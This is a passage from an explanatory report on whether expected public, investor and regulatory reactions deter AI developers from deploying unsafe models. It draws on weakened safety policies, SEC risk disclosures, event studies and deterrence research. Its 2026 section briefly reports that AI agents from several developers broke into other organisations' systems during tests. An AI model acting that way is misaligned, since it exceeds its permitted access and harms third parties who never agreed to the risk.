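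The promise to acknowledge the change matters most for deterrence because it gives the public a chance to object. But with the clause in place, OpenAI also has a reply ready, that a rival had already made the world more dangerous. A company that expects people to accept that excuse will expect a smaller reaction.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short. It said its previous policy had committed it to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now argued that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", and that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

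The new policy separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will promote the industry-wide recommendations by example and by lobbying, but said "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company also began to require a published plan, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, for improving its security and safeguards.

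Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It gave up the commitment before any competitor had forced it to, because it thought that keeping the commitment might one day be a mistake. The argument resembles one in Tan's model of two rivals, in which a company that believes it is safer than its competitor has more reason to go first. The argument may be correct, but any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use it.

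In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi concluded that Anthropic now had "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". In his reading, the company promises to make a good argument for each release but judges for itself whether the argument is good. He sympathized somewhat, since nobody can list in advance every danger that should stop a release, but he thought being unable to name any was a bad sign.

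Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, was harsher. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she said the change dropped a "veneer of safety" that the company had used to market itself. She also thought Anthropic's policies had always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as errors and fraud.

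Anthropic could surely have predicted criticism like this, but it changed the policy anyway. Customers did not visibly punish it. Its revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Yeni Şafak, although nobody can tell how much it would have grown under the old pledge. Few business customers read safety policies, and those who do may have been reassured that their supplier was less likely to stop work. The episode suggests that when no incident has happened, the expected reaction to weakening a promise is too small to stop a leading company from doing so.

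### What listed companies tell investors

Policies are voluntary, and a company can rewrite them, but American law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose their material risks to investors. These are risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy or sell. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

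These warnings can give a rough picture of the reactions a company expects. They should mention harm to other people if the company thinks that harm will lead to lawsuits, fines or lost customers. If it expects no such cost, it has no duty to tell investors about the harm.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared the warnings with actual incidents. They collected 9,001 AI incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026 from three public databases, along with 18,229 filings by 328 companies involved in at least one incident. Two language models sorted the incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. The main model's agreement with a human coder was 0.92, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

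The comparison covers only the 1,901 incidents with a company filing from before the incident and another from after it. The table shows whether the company had warned about that type of risk beforehand, and whether it then either warned about it in its next regular filing or reported the incident itself.

| | Had warned before | Had not warned before |
|---|---|---|
| **Warned or reported afterwards** | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
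| **Did neither afterwards** | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

In half the cases, the company never mentioned the type of harm its system had caused, even counting a general sentence about AI producing harmful content as a warning about any particular case of it.

In their filings, the companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, meaning errors, breakdowns and security holes, but for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and the concentration of power. Alphabet, which owns Google, provides an example of each. In November 2024 its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet had warned investors about harm of that type. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet's filings before and after contained no warning about that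 type of harm.

To check whether this gap only reflected which companies issue many warnings, Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. After shuffling, advance warnings would have covered 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms. The actual figures were 62% and 1%. The same pattern appeared separately at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.

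The researchers explain the difference by whether anyone can make the company pay. A person whose privacy a company has violated can complain or sue, but harm to a country's news media falls on everyone, so hardly anyone has a claim. Discrimination and privacy incidents fell in between, with companies disclosing the risk in fewer than half of them. But the researchers could see only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost, so some companies may have paid for social harms without mentioning the risk.

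If the explanation is right, an expected reaction deters some harms much more than others. A developer that fears lawsuits may test carefully whether its chatbot encourages suicide but pay little attention to how its products affect newspapers. The same division seems to exist even among fraud cases. Companies never disclosed the risk in 42% of fraud cases, many of which involved scam advertisements on a platform, where the victims bore the loss.

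The study also casts some doubt on the idea that big firms have more to lose. Amazon had a warning about the relevant type of risk in force for only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of its 72. The researchers suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in companies of that size. Tesla, whose driver-assistance features are central to its business, had such a warning in force for 93% of its incidents.

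Incidents rarely changed what companies wrote. Of the 1,049 incidents with no earlier warning, 9% led to a disclosure afterwards. When a warning already existed, companies added nothing about the risk in 88% of cases. Tesla named its Full Self-Driving feature in a filing after a fatal crash, but this was unusual. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves. If executives had revised their estimates of the public reaction after each incident, there would probably have been more such changes, though lawyers also tend to reuse wording that has caused no trouble.

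Companies have nevertheless become more aware of the risks. They failed to disclose the relevant risk in 68% of incidents in 2022 and in 26% in the first half of 2026. Disclosure started to improve after ChatGPT came out, and companies began disclosing new types of risk at about the same time rather than copying the first to do so.

The databases depend on press coverage and over-represent large English-speaking companies. The study also covers only companies registered with the SEC, which is a bigger problem for judging AI developers. It leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private for the whole period, although OpenAI had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

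### Anthropic's warnings

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), with the SEC on 26 October 2026. The prospectus has more than 90 pages on risks and describes several circumstances in which Anthropic expects a backlash.

A developer could face a backlash over its own incident or over a serious incident at a rival. On the first, Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic warned its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, which could make safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm more likely.

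Anthropic told investors that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The company also warned that people could object if it failed to take a position on political and social questions, according to NDTV Profit.

Of these, only the reaction to Anthropic's own incidents gives it a clear reason to test a model for longer. More testing does not prevent a rival's incident, and the political backlash may even discourage caution if officials think a delay expresses the views they dislike. A developer can therefore fear many kinds of reaction and still have little incentive to be careful.

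The cost of a very large incident is also uncertain, because Anthropic may not be able to insure against it. CBS News quotes the company's warning that "no single insurer", and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A lack of insurance strengthens deterrence for moderate losses, since the company would have to pay for them itself. It makes less difference for losses greater than everything the company owns, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth.

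Anthropic's shareholders also have limited power to demand either more caution or less. According to the cover of its *Form S-1*, the founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on most questions through one special share. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, will generally be able to choose most of the board. Investors can push the price down by selling their shares, but they cannot outvote the founders. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is also legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. This gives the directors a reason to be careful regardless of public reaction, and some protection if caution proves expensive.

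Anthropic warned that its safety measures might let less constrained competitors improve their models faster, according to Yeni Şafak. thezvi, who read the company's filing closely, thought it understated how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company on its own initiative, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. That matches the policy it adopted in February.

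Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus written for the public, which SEC rules do not require. Allmendinger and colleagues similarly argue, in more technical terms, that companies should have to disclose harm to other people even when it never costs the company anything.

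### Why a warning does not show restraint

A risk factor is weak evidence of whether a company did anything, because the law gives companies a reason to include warnings. Nobody sues if Anthropic warns of a backlash that never comes, but if it fails to mention one that does, investors who lost money may claim that the company misled them.

Warnings can become less informative when companies issue them whatever their level of risk, as happened in cybersecurity. In research that Allmendinger and colleagues review, companies that warned of cyber risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. After the SEC issued guidance on the subject in 2011, companies began to warn of cyber risks regardless of their exposure, and the link between warnings and breaches weakened.

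Jiang and colleagues, whose study Allmendinger and colleagues cite, found that share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have accounted for the risk when they bought the shares, or felt less deceived. A company worried about its share price could therefore protect itself by disclosing the risk in its annual report, which costs far less than delaying a model.

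Disclosure sometimes does make companies safer. Injuries in American mines fell after mine operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings. But those operators had to report what had already happened, which outsiders could hold against them, whereas an AI company's risk factors mostly describe what might happen. Allmendinger and colleagues found that some AI companies changed their conduct, but they attribute the changes to regulators, courts and the press, not to anything in the companies' filings. Cruise, a self-driving car company, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

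To show restraint, a company would have to tell investors what it had held back and why. Anthropic did this once, disclosing that it had delayed the start of training on a new base model for more than a month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This is much better evidence than a list of possible dangers, because it describes something the company did, and investors could hold the company responsible if the account were false. But Anthropic said it delayed training to protect the model's weights from theft, which it would have wanted to do whatever the public thought.

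## How costly past reactions have been

A developer that warns investors about a backlash still has to guess what one would cost. Other companies rarely publish what past backlashes cost them, and their accounts don't show lost sales. Researchers therefore usually start with the share price.

### Measuring a reaction by the share price

An event study measures how far a company's share price moved around a piece of news, beyond what the market alone would explain. The researcher finds the day investors first heard the news, then uses the share's price over the previous months to estimate how it normally moves with the market. The researcher uses that estimate to predict the share's return on the day of the news. The difference between the actual return and the predicted one is called the abnormal return.

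Suppose a company worth $100 billion falls 5% on a day when the market falls 2%. If its shares normally move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, the market accounts for 2.4 points of the fall. The other 2.6 points, or $2.6 billion, are abnormal. The researcher then checks how often the shares stray that far from the prediction on ordinary days. If it happens every couple of weeks, the $2.6 billion may be noise.

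The researcher estimates the reputational penalty by subtracting expected fines, damages and repair costs from the abnormal loss. If investors in the example expect $600 million in fines and damages and $200 million in repairs, the reputational penalty is $1.8 billion. This figure also includes losses that aren't reputational, such as the profit a company will give up by adding safeguards to a chatbot that sold well partly because it had few.

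Event studies can misstate a company's loss if other news arrives on the same day, or if the story leaks beforehand and the price has already fallen. When one company's incident lowers share prices across the sector, subtracting the sector's fall also removes part of the company's own loss. Averaging over dozens or hundreds of events helps with the first problem, because unrelated good and bad news tends to cancel out, but most claims about what AI incidents cost are based on one company on one day.

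### Bard, and a warning from Amazon

In the best-known example, Alphabet lost $100 billion of its market value on 8 February 2023, after an advertisement showed Google's chatbot Bard giving a wrong answer about a space telescope (Coulter and Bensinger, 2023). Its shares fell 7.7% that day (Valetkevitch, 2023), while the S&P 500 fell 1.1% and the Nasdaq 1.7%. Subtracting either index's fall leaves an abnormal fall of 6.0 to 6.6%, or roughly $78 billion to $86 billion.

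That is still an enormous sum, but the wrong answer probably doesn't account for all of it. Coulter and Bensinger also blamed a company event that failed to impress and a fear that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Since investors were reacting to all of this on the same day, an event study can't separate the effects.

The distinction matters for deterrence because investors who sold over Bard's unreliability gave Google a reason to test it for longer, while those who sold because Google was behind Microsoft gave it a reason to hurry.

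In October 2018 Reuters revealed that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm that marked down women's CVs. In his doctoral thesis, *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) notes that Amazon's shares fell 8% between 9 and 11 October, from $93.52 to $85.97, and suggests that the news may have been responsible. He doesn't compare Amazon with the market, so he can't separate the effect of the news from market-wide price movements.

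Most of the fall came on 10 October, when nearly all stocks fell. Wieczner (2018), in *Black Wednesday?*, reported that every company in the Dow Jones index lost value and only 17 in the S&P 500 gained any. The table combines her figures with those of Heimer (2018) and of Pressman (2018), in *Tech Stocks From Apple to Amazon Got Crushed Today. Here’s Why*.

| Share or index | Fall on 10 October 2018 |
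|---|---|
| Netflix | 8.4% |
| Salesforce | 7% |
| Amazon | 6.2% |
| Alphabet | 5% |
| Nasdaq | 4.1% |
| Facebook | 4.1% |
| S&P 500 | 3.3% |

Pressman attributed the technology companies' losses to rising interest rates and didn't mention the algorithm. If Amazon's shares normally moved 1.5% for each 1% move in the S&P 500, a plausible figure for a fast-growing technology company, the market's fall accounts for about 5 of the 6.2 points. The rest is worth about $11 billion, compared with $74 billion for the unadjusted two-day fall, and a share like Amazon's often departs that much from its expected move for no particular reason. On 11 October, Amazon and the S&P 500 each fell about 2% more.

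Narayanan also looked at Apple and Estée Lauder. Apple's shares rose slightly after customers alleged that its credit card gave women lower limits, and he suggests that a dividend may have hidden the damage. Estée Lauder's shares fell 11% in the two weeks before a BBC documentary about workers who lost their jobs after an algorithm assessed them. Those two weeks included the early part of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and new lockdowns in China, where Estée Lauder sells a lot of cosmetics. If a researcher blames the incident when the price falls and looks for another cause when it rises, the incident will always appear costly.

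### Incidents that somebody noticed

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects incidents involving chatbots and similar products and records what happened afterwards to the deployer, meaning the organisation that put the product in front of users. The researchers, from the AI testing company Giskard AI, reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and the news. They kept 68 in which the conversation was public, the evidence was credible, and the failure could have harmed the deployer. Where an incident harmed the deployer in several ways, they counted only the most serious harm.

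Damage to reputation was the main harm in almost 90% of cases. In about a fifth of those, or roughly a dozen, the deployer suffered severe consequences and often had to take the system offline. Examples include the parcel company DPD's chatbot, which swore at a customer, and Microsoft's Tay. Financial loss was the main harm in only two cases, one of which involved Bard.

The 90% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Le Jeune and colleagues rated a case as highly severe if, for example, major international media had covered it critically, and they didn't measure lost sales or falling share prices for each incident. Bad publicity therefore counted as the damage and was also how they learned about incidents. A chatbot that gave one customer terrible advice in private couldn't enter the collection. The researchers say that relying on public reports probably influenced this result.

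After these incidents, deployers changed nothing about how the system operated in 69% of cases, patched it in 19%, and shut it down in 12%. Most deployers apparently judged the embarrassment to be less of a burden than a repair, even though every incident in the collection had become public.

These deployers didn't always develop the models they used, either. Le Jeune and colleagues traced 76% of the incidents to flaws in the model, which a company like DPD may have bought from someone else. As with the travel agency's chatbot, the bad publicity may then barely affect the developer.

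Larger collections have the same selection problem. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combined three databases into 9,705 articles, all from the news media. It found some response to the problem in 6,893 of them, or 71%, although it counts avoidance and denial as a response. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 31% of cases in which Le Jeune and colleagues found a patch or a shutdown, because they counted incidents rather than articles, and reporters presumably write more articles about an incident when somebody responds to it.

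Collections of AI incidents include only those that somebody noticed, so they overstate the average cost of an incident. They are more useful for estimating what happens once the public finds out.

### Whether it matters who was harmed

Economists have studied reputational penalties in other industries for decades, with much larger samples than those available for AI incidents. *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (Karpoff and Lott, 1993) examined 132 cases of alleged or proven corporate fraud in the United States between 1978 and 1987. Fines and other court-imposed costs accounted for less than a tenth of the companies' loss in market value, and Karpoff and Lott attributed most of the rest to reputation.

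The result was different for pollution. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) covers 478 violations by listed companies between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell significantly, but the losses were about the same size as the legal penalties. Investors seem to have expected polluters to pay little beyond those penalties.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) compared fines with reputational losses in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*. They studied British companies punished by the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange. These cases are useful to study because both bodies usually kept an investigation quiet until it was over, so investors learned about the misconduct and the exact fine at the same time. On average, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine, but it appeared only when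 the company had wronged its customers or investors. When the misconduct harmed people who did no business with the company, the share price if anything rose slightly.

The usual explanation is that a company's reputation is what its trading partners expect from it. A bank's customers who learn that it has cheated other customers may leave or demand better terms, because they could be next. People living beside a polluted river may be furious, but they don't buy the factory's chemicals, so they have no business to take away and have to rely on a court or a regulator.

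If this holds for AI, the size of a reaction would depend heavily on who was harmed. Suppose an incident leads to a $100 million fine. By the British ratio, a developer that harmed its own customers would lose about $1 billion in total, while one that harmed strangers would lose only the fine. In the earlier example, where ten weeks of testing cost $200 million, waiting would be worth $18 million to the first developer and $1.8 million to the second. Neither amount would change the decision, but a developer would have ten times as much reason to protect its customers as to protect everyone else.

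Many AI incidents harm outsiders, such as people shown in deepfake videos, newspapers that lose readers to AI summaries, and companies whose servers an AI agent breaks into. The theory also fits Allmendinger and colleagues' finding that listed companies almost never warn investors about harm to society at large.

There is good reason to doubt that the rule fully applies to AI incidents, because customers can learn about their own risk from harm to a stranger. Buyers learn little about the quality of a factory's chemicals from its river pollution, but an agent that breaks into a stranger's server is often the same product that customers run inside their own networks, with access to their files and passwords. A bank deciding whether to use the agent therefore has a strong reason to care about the break-in, even though the bank wasn't the victim.

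But a break-in also shows that the model is very capable. Some customers want such a model, for instance to test their own defences, and investors may take the break-in as a sign that the developer is ahead. Armour, Mayer and Polo found a slight rise in share prices in cases of harm to third parties. The same could happen in AI, though nobody has yet run a study large enough to find out.

### Cars, aircraft and a diabetes drug

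In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected several severe cases from other industries to help design a simulation of the AI market. They chose cases in which an incident had clearly shifted market share, so these cases show how bad a reaction can get rather than how bad it usually is.

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, lost its whole robotaxi business. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The accident led to the software recall, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise later admitted that its report to federal regulators had left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi work in December 2024, citing the time and money it would still need and growing competition, so the accident was probably not the only cause. As the research on third parties would predict,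 the victim was a pedestrian rather than a passenger, and the decisive action came from a regulator.

The diabetes drug Avandia is an example of customers leaving on their own. In 2007 researchers linked it to heart problems, and the US drug regulator required a prominent warning. Dave and colleagues calculate that among Medicaid patients in the Northeast, Avandia's share of prescriptions for drugs of its type fell from 56% to 19%. Doctors could easily switch to a similar drug, whose use rose, whereas businesses find it harder to switch AI models.

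Boeing's 737 MAX lies between these two cases. Two crashes killed 346 people, most of them passengers of the airlines that buy Boeing's planes. In 2018, the 737 made up 48% of combined deliveries of the 737 and its rival, the Airbus A320 family. Its share fell to 9% in 2020 and had recovered only to 31% by 2024. But regulators had grounded the MAX for most of the low period, so these figures reflect the government ban at least as much as airlines' preferences.

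Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests harmed the people who breathed the exhaust and deceived the drivers who had paid for a clean car. Dave and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bachmann and others, who estimated that the scandal's damage to the reputation of other German carmakers was equivalent to a 34.6% reduction in their annual US sales. Some drivers who gave up on Volkswagen bought another German car instead, which reduced the net loss to 23.5%. The other carmakers had not been caught in this fraud, but buyers apparently drew conclusions about German engineering in general, so a company can lose sales over another company's misconduct.

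Dave and colleagues also cite Rhee and Haunschild's 2006 study of recalls in the American car industry, which found that well-regarded companies suffer more from each recall. Rhee and Haunschild called this the "liability of good reputation". Buyers who expect a reliable car are more disappointed when it is recalled. This suggests that Anthropic, which has made safety part of its brand, would lose more from an AI incident than a company that had promised little. That gives Anthropic a stronger incentive to be careful, but it also makes building a reputation for safety riskier.

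The timing of an incident may matter as well. In the simulation, one AI company ended with 7% to 44% of the market in the five runs where it had a critical incident early, before it had built a large share. In the eight runs where its first critical incident came later, it ended with 32% to 73%, hardly different from the 39% to 74% in the seven runs without one. The researchers warn that the runs cover only a few histories of incidents, and they chose the strength of the market's reaction themselves. A real company with a large share might still be less vulnerable, because it too would have more customers who would find it difficult to leave.

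### Revenue and Anthropic's listing in 2026

The most direct evidence about leading AI developers comes from 2026, when agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. If the two companies' customers had reacted as severely as Avandia's did, the companies' sales should have fallen.

Even by the lowest reported figure, OpenAI's revenue grew after the incidents. Its annualised revenue, roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was reportedly above $40 billion in mid-August. In October a source told Reuters that it had reached $50 billion and that OpenAI expected $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). This conflicts with an Axios report from late September that had already put it near $70 billion, though that figure may have been the forecast. All of these figures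 come from unnamed sources at a time when OpenAI was raising money.

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it had to file them with the regulator. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that its annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion from a month earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, compared with about 1,500 in 2025.

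Anthropic's revenue growth may have slowed just after it disclosed its break-ins, which could suggest that the disclosure cost it revenue. A source told Reuters that its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If that is right, it grew by no more than about $6 billion in August and September together, then by $10 billion in October alone. But thezvi blamed weak growth in the third quarter on unpopular Claude models and competition from GPT-6 Astra, and the revenue figures don't show which explanation is right.

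Investors showed little sign of holding the incidents against Anthropic when its shares began trading on 19 November. The company sold them at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and they closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At the time, the Nasdaq was more than 11% below its early October level.

Before the listing, prospective buyers lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion in November. The Paypers links the first cut to a company briefing on its finances and the second to a 6.4% fall in the Nasdaq 100 index on a single day. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that AI investors' doubts were about heavy spending and debt.

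An event study of the summer's incidents is impossible because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares at the time. The share prices of their investors are a poor substitute. Amazon, for example, owns nearly 15% of Anthropic, so if an incident cut Anthropic's $1.3 trillion value by 10%, Amazon's stake would lose about $20 billion. That is less than 1% of Amazon's value, and its shares move by that much on an ordinary day.

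Even with Anthropic now listed, investors' reaction is hard to measure cleanly. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investment site, reports that the shares closed about 16% higher, at $106.45, on 30 November, the day the company announced it was delaying its next model. That was more than twice the gain of the first hours. But a widely followed share index added Anthropic at the close of trading that same day, which forced funds that copy the index to buy. The shares had also traded on only six earlier days, far too few to estimate how they normally move with the market. Scripps News reports that Amodei himself wrote of "costly delays", so the company evidently doesn't regard waiting as a way to raise its share price.

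More basically, revenue growth doesn't show what would have happened without the incidents. If Anthropic would otherwise have reached $90 billion in annual sales by the end of October, the incidents cost it $9 billion a year, even though its revenue still grew very quickly. Demand for AI was rising so fast in 2026 that it could have hidden billions of dollars in lost sales. OpenAI had also cut the prices of its cheaper models, which it said had increased usage.

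Researchers usually estimate the sales a company lost to an incident by comparing it with a similar company that had no incident. That is difficult here because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed break-ins by their models in 2026. If business customers grew warier of AI agents in general, as American drivers apparently did of German cars, all three would have lost sales together, and comparing them would miss the loss.

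## Whether credibility matters more than size

Past reactions give a developer only a rough idea of how much the next one would harm it, and even less evidence of how likely a reaction is. If the public could increase only the size or the likelihood of its reaction, it would help to know which does more to deter developers from deploying an unsafe model.

### Likelier or larger

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard answer in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). He assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. Doubling the chance of conviction while halving the punishment leaves the average loss the same, so it makes no difference to a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average. A risk-averse person dreads a rare, heavy punishment more than a frequent, light one, so raising the punishment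 deters that person more than raising the chance of conviction. The reverse is true for someone who enjoys risk.

The developer in the earlier example is risk-neutral. Waiting ten weeks saves it an expected $90 million (0.06 × 0.3 × $5 billion) and costs $200 million. Tripling either the probability of a public reaction (from 0.3 to 0.9) or the cost of that reaction (from $5 billion to $15 billion) raises the expected saving to $270 million, so the developer waits.

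Judges tended to disagree with this equality. Becker quotes one, Lord Shawness, who said in 1965 that certainty of detection was "far more important than severity of punishment". Becker replied that if the judges were right, criminals must on balance like risk.

He also noticed that catching people costs more than threatening them. If only the average loss mattered, a government could save money by catching almost nobody and punishing those few severely, which is roughly what English-speaking countries did in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But he warned that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh.

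AI companies could benefit from the same reluctance. A regulator might threaten to take a leading model off the market permanently, but the developer knows that businesses that rely on it would object. If tripling the cost of the reaction to $15 billion makes officials half as likely to go through with it, waiting saves an expected $135 million (0.06 × 0.15 × $15 billion), and the developer releases the model without waiting.

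### When a firm has only so much to lose

Probability and size also stop mattering equally when a reaction could cost a firm more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses the term "judgment proof" for people and firms that cannot pay in full what they legally owe for the harm they cause. Suppose the developer in the example has only $6 billion to lose, counting its insurance.

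| Reaction | Probability | Cost on paper | Most the firm can lose | Saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | $5 billion | $5 billion | $90 million |
| Three times as likely | 90% | $5 billion | $5 billion | $270 million |
| Three times as large | 30% | $15 billion | $6 billion | $108 million |
| Certain but small | 100% | $1 billion | $1 billion | $60 million |

Only the likelier reaction makes this developer wait. Even if the less likely reaction cost a trillion dollars on paper, waiting would save the developer only $108 million, because it would go bankrupt after losing the first $6 billion. If the public is less than 56% likely to react, no threatened cost is large enough to make the developer wait.

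The last row shows that credibility also has a limit. A reaction that costs less than about $3.3 billion would not deter this developer even if it were certain.

Anthropic, valued at around $1.3 trillion, is nowhere near the limit of what it can lose, so a $15 billion reaction would hurt it three times as much as a $5 billion one. The limit matters more for a small developer, a company that has put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, or a catastrophe that would bankrupt any company. Shavell (2005) returned to the problem with a model of individuals who might cause more harm than they could pay for, and found that they take part in the risky activity too often. He thought many, but not all, of his conclusions would carry over to firms.

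In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan criticized scholars for grouping together injurers who cannot pay and injurers who escape liability altogether. The distinction matters for policy because a law requiring small AI developers to carry insurance would raise the amount they could lose, but would do nothing about incidents that outsiders never trace to anyone.

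The people who approve a release can lose their jobs, bonuses and reputations, and a scandal probably doesn't have to be nearly as large to do that as it does to ruin the company. If a $5 billion scandal would already end an executive's career, a $15 billion scandal would worry her only a little more, whereas tripling the chance of a scandal would triple the chance that her career ends. If such people make the decision, the credibility of a public reaction may matter more than its size, even at a company as rich as Anthropic. This is an inference from how careers work, and nobody has tested it at an AI company.

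### What crime research has found

The best evidence on certainty and severity comes from criminology. In *Deterrence*, a chapter that restates his widely cited 2013 review, Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. He was sceptical of much of the earlier research. Studies in the 1960s and 1970s compared crime rates and prison terms across American states, but they couldn't separate cause from effect, because high crime can lead to harsher sentences and harsher sentences can reduce crime.

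He found five studies of the threat of prison convincing.

| Threat | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jail, even briefly, for not paying a court fine | Offenders assigned at random to different ways of collecting the fine | The threat of imminent jail was a powerful incentive to pay |
| 25 years or more for a third serious felony in California | People with two such convictions, and people tried twice but convicted once | Arrests about 20% lower among those facing a third |
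| Longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia | Richmond and similar cities; adults and juveniles | No apparent effect |
| Adult courts from age 18 in Florida | Offending before and after the 18th birthday | A tiny fall, indistinguishable from zero |
| Adult courts at the age of majority across the US | What young men said in a national survey | They thought jail likelier, but did not clearly offend less |

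Nagin interpreted these results to mean that the first few days or months of punishment deter people, but adding years to an already long sentence deters hardly anyone else. The California law had some effect, but locking people up for decades cost far more than the crimes it prevented would have.

Nagin emphasizes that the researchers who ran the fines experiment called its result "the miracle of the cells". Jail was unpleasant as well as nearly certain for people who didn't pay. A near-certain but trivial threat would presumably not have worked, just as the certain $1 billion reaction in the example fails to deter.

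The evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime comes mostly from changes in policing. During terrorism alerts in Washington in 2002 and 2003, the number of police around the National Mall reportedly rose by half, and crime fell. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, researchers roughly doubled patrols in some high-crime spots, and total crime calls there fell by 6% to 13% compared with similar spots.

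Nagin believes that police deter crime mostly by patrolling, rather than by investigating afterward, because a potential thief who sees an officer gives up before committing the crime. He found little evidence that answering calls faster or investigating better makes arrests much more likely. If that holds for AI, evaluators who work inside a company before a release may deter unsafe deployment more than an inquiry after an incident.

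The case for certainty is strong, but narrower than people often claim. The US National Institute of Justice, summarising Nagin's review in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), described the certainty of being caught as a "vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin points out that punishment depends on the successive probabilities of arrest, prosecution, conviction and sentence, and that nearly all the evidence concerns arrest. The two studies of young offenders fit his caution, since neither found a clear effect even though punishment becomes both more certain and more severe at adulthood.

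### From street crime to companies

One of Nagin's explanations for why arrest deters crime applies quite well to AI developers. People who are arrested can lose friends, work and standing whatever the court later decides, and these informal penalties may be far worse than the sentence. Similarly, a developer whose model causes an incident starts losing customers and staff when the news breaks, perhaps years before any judgment. The rough equivalent of arrest is outsiders finding out about the incident and tracing it to the right company.

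The studies cover crimes such as robbery, gun crime and drug dealing, and none covers companies. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, while fraud was less affected. Fraud is the closest of these crimes to a business decision, and the amount of it evidently depended less on street policing.

Severity may deter companies better than it deters robbers. A young man deciding whether to rob a shop barely thinks about the twentieth year of a prison sentence, but a company's lawyers do think about the second billion dollars of a fine, which hurts about as much as the first and may fall due at the same time. Nagin's finding that lengthening prison terms adds less and less deterrence may therefore not apply to fines. Crime research gives some reason to expect credibility to matter more than size, but the question is not settled for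 AI developers.

### Why a reaction may not follow

People can react to an incident only after someone notices it, which can take months. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, examined 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2014 and early 2025 and found an average delay of 170 days between an incident and its report. These incidents are probably among the easier ones to notice, because crashes happen in public and California requires companies testing self-driving cars there to report every collision. An agent's misbehavior inside a company's own network is not publicly visible in the same way.

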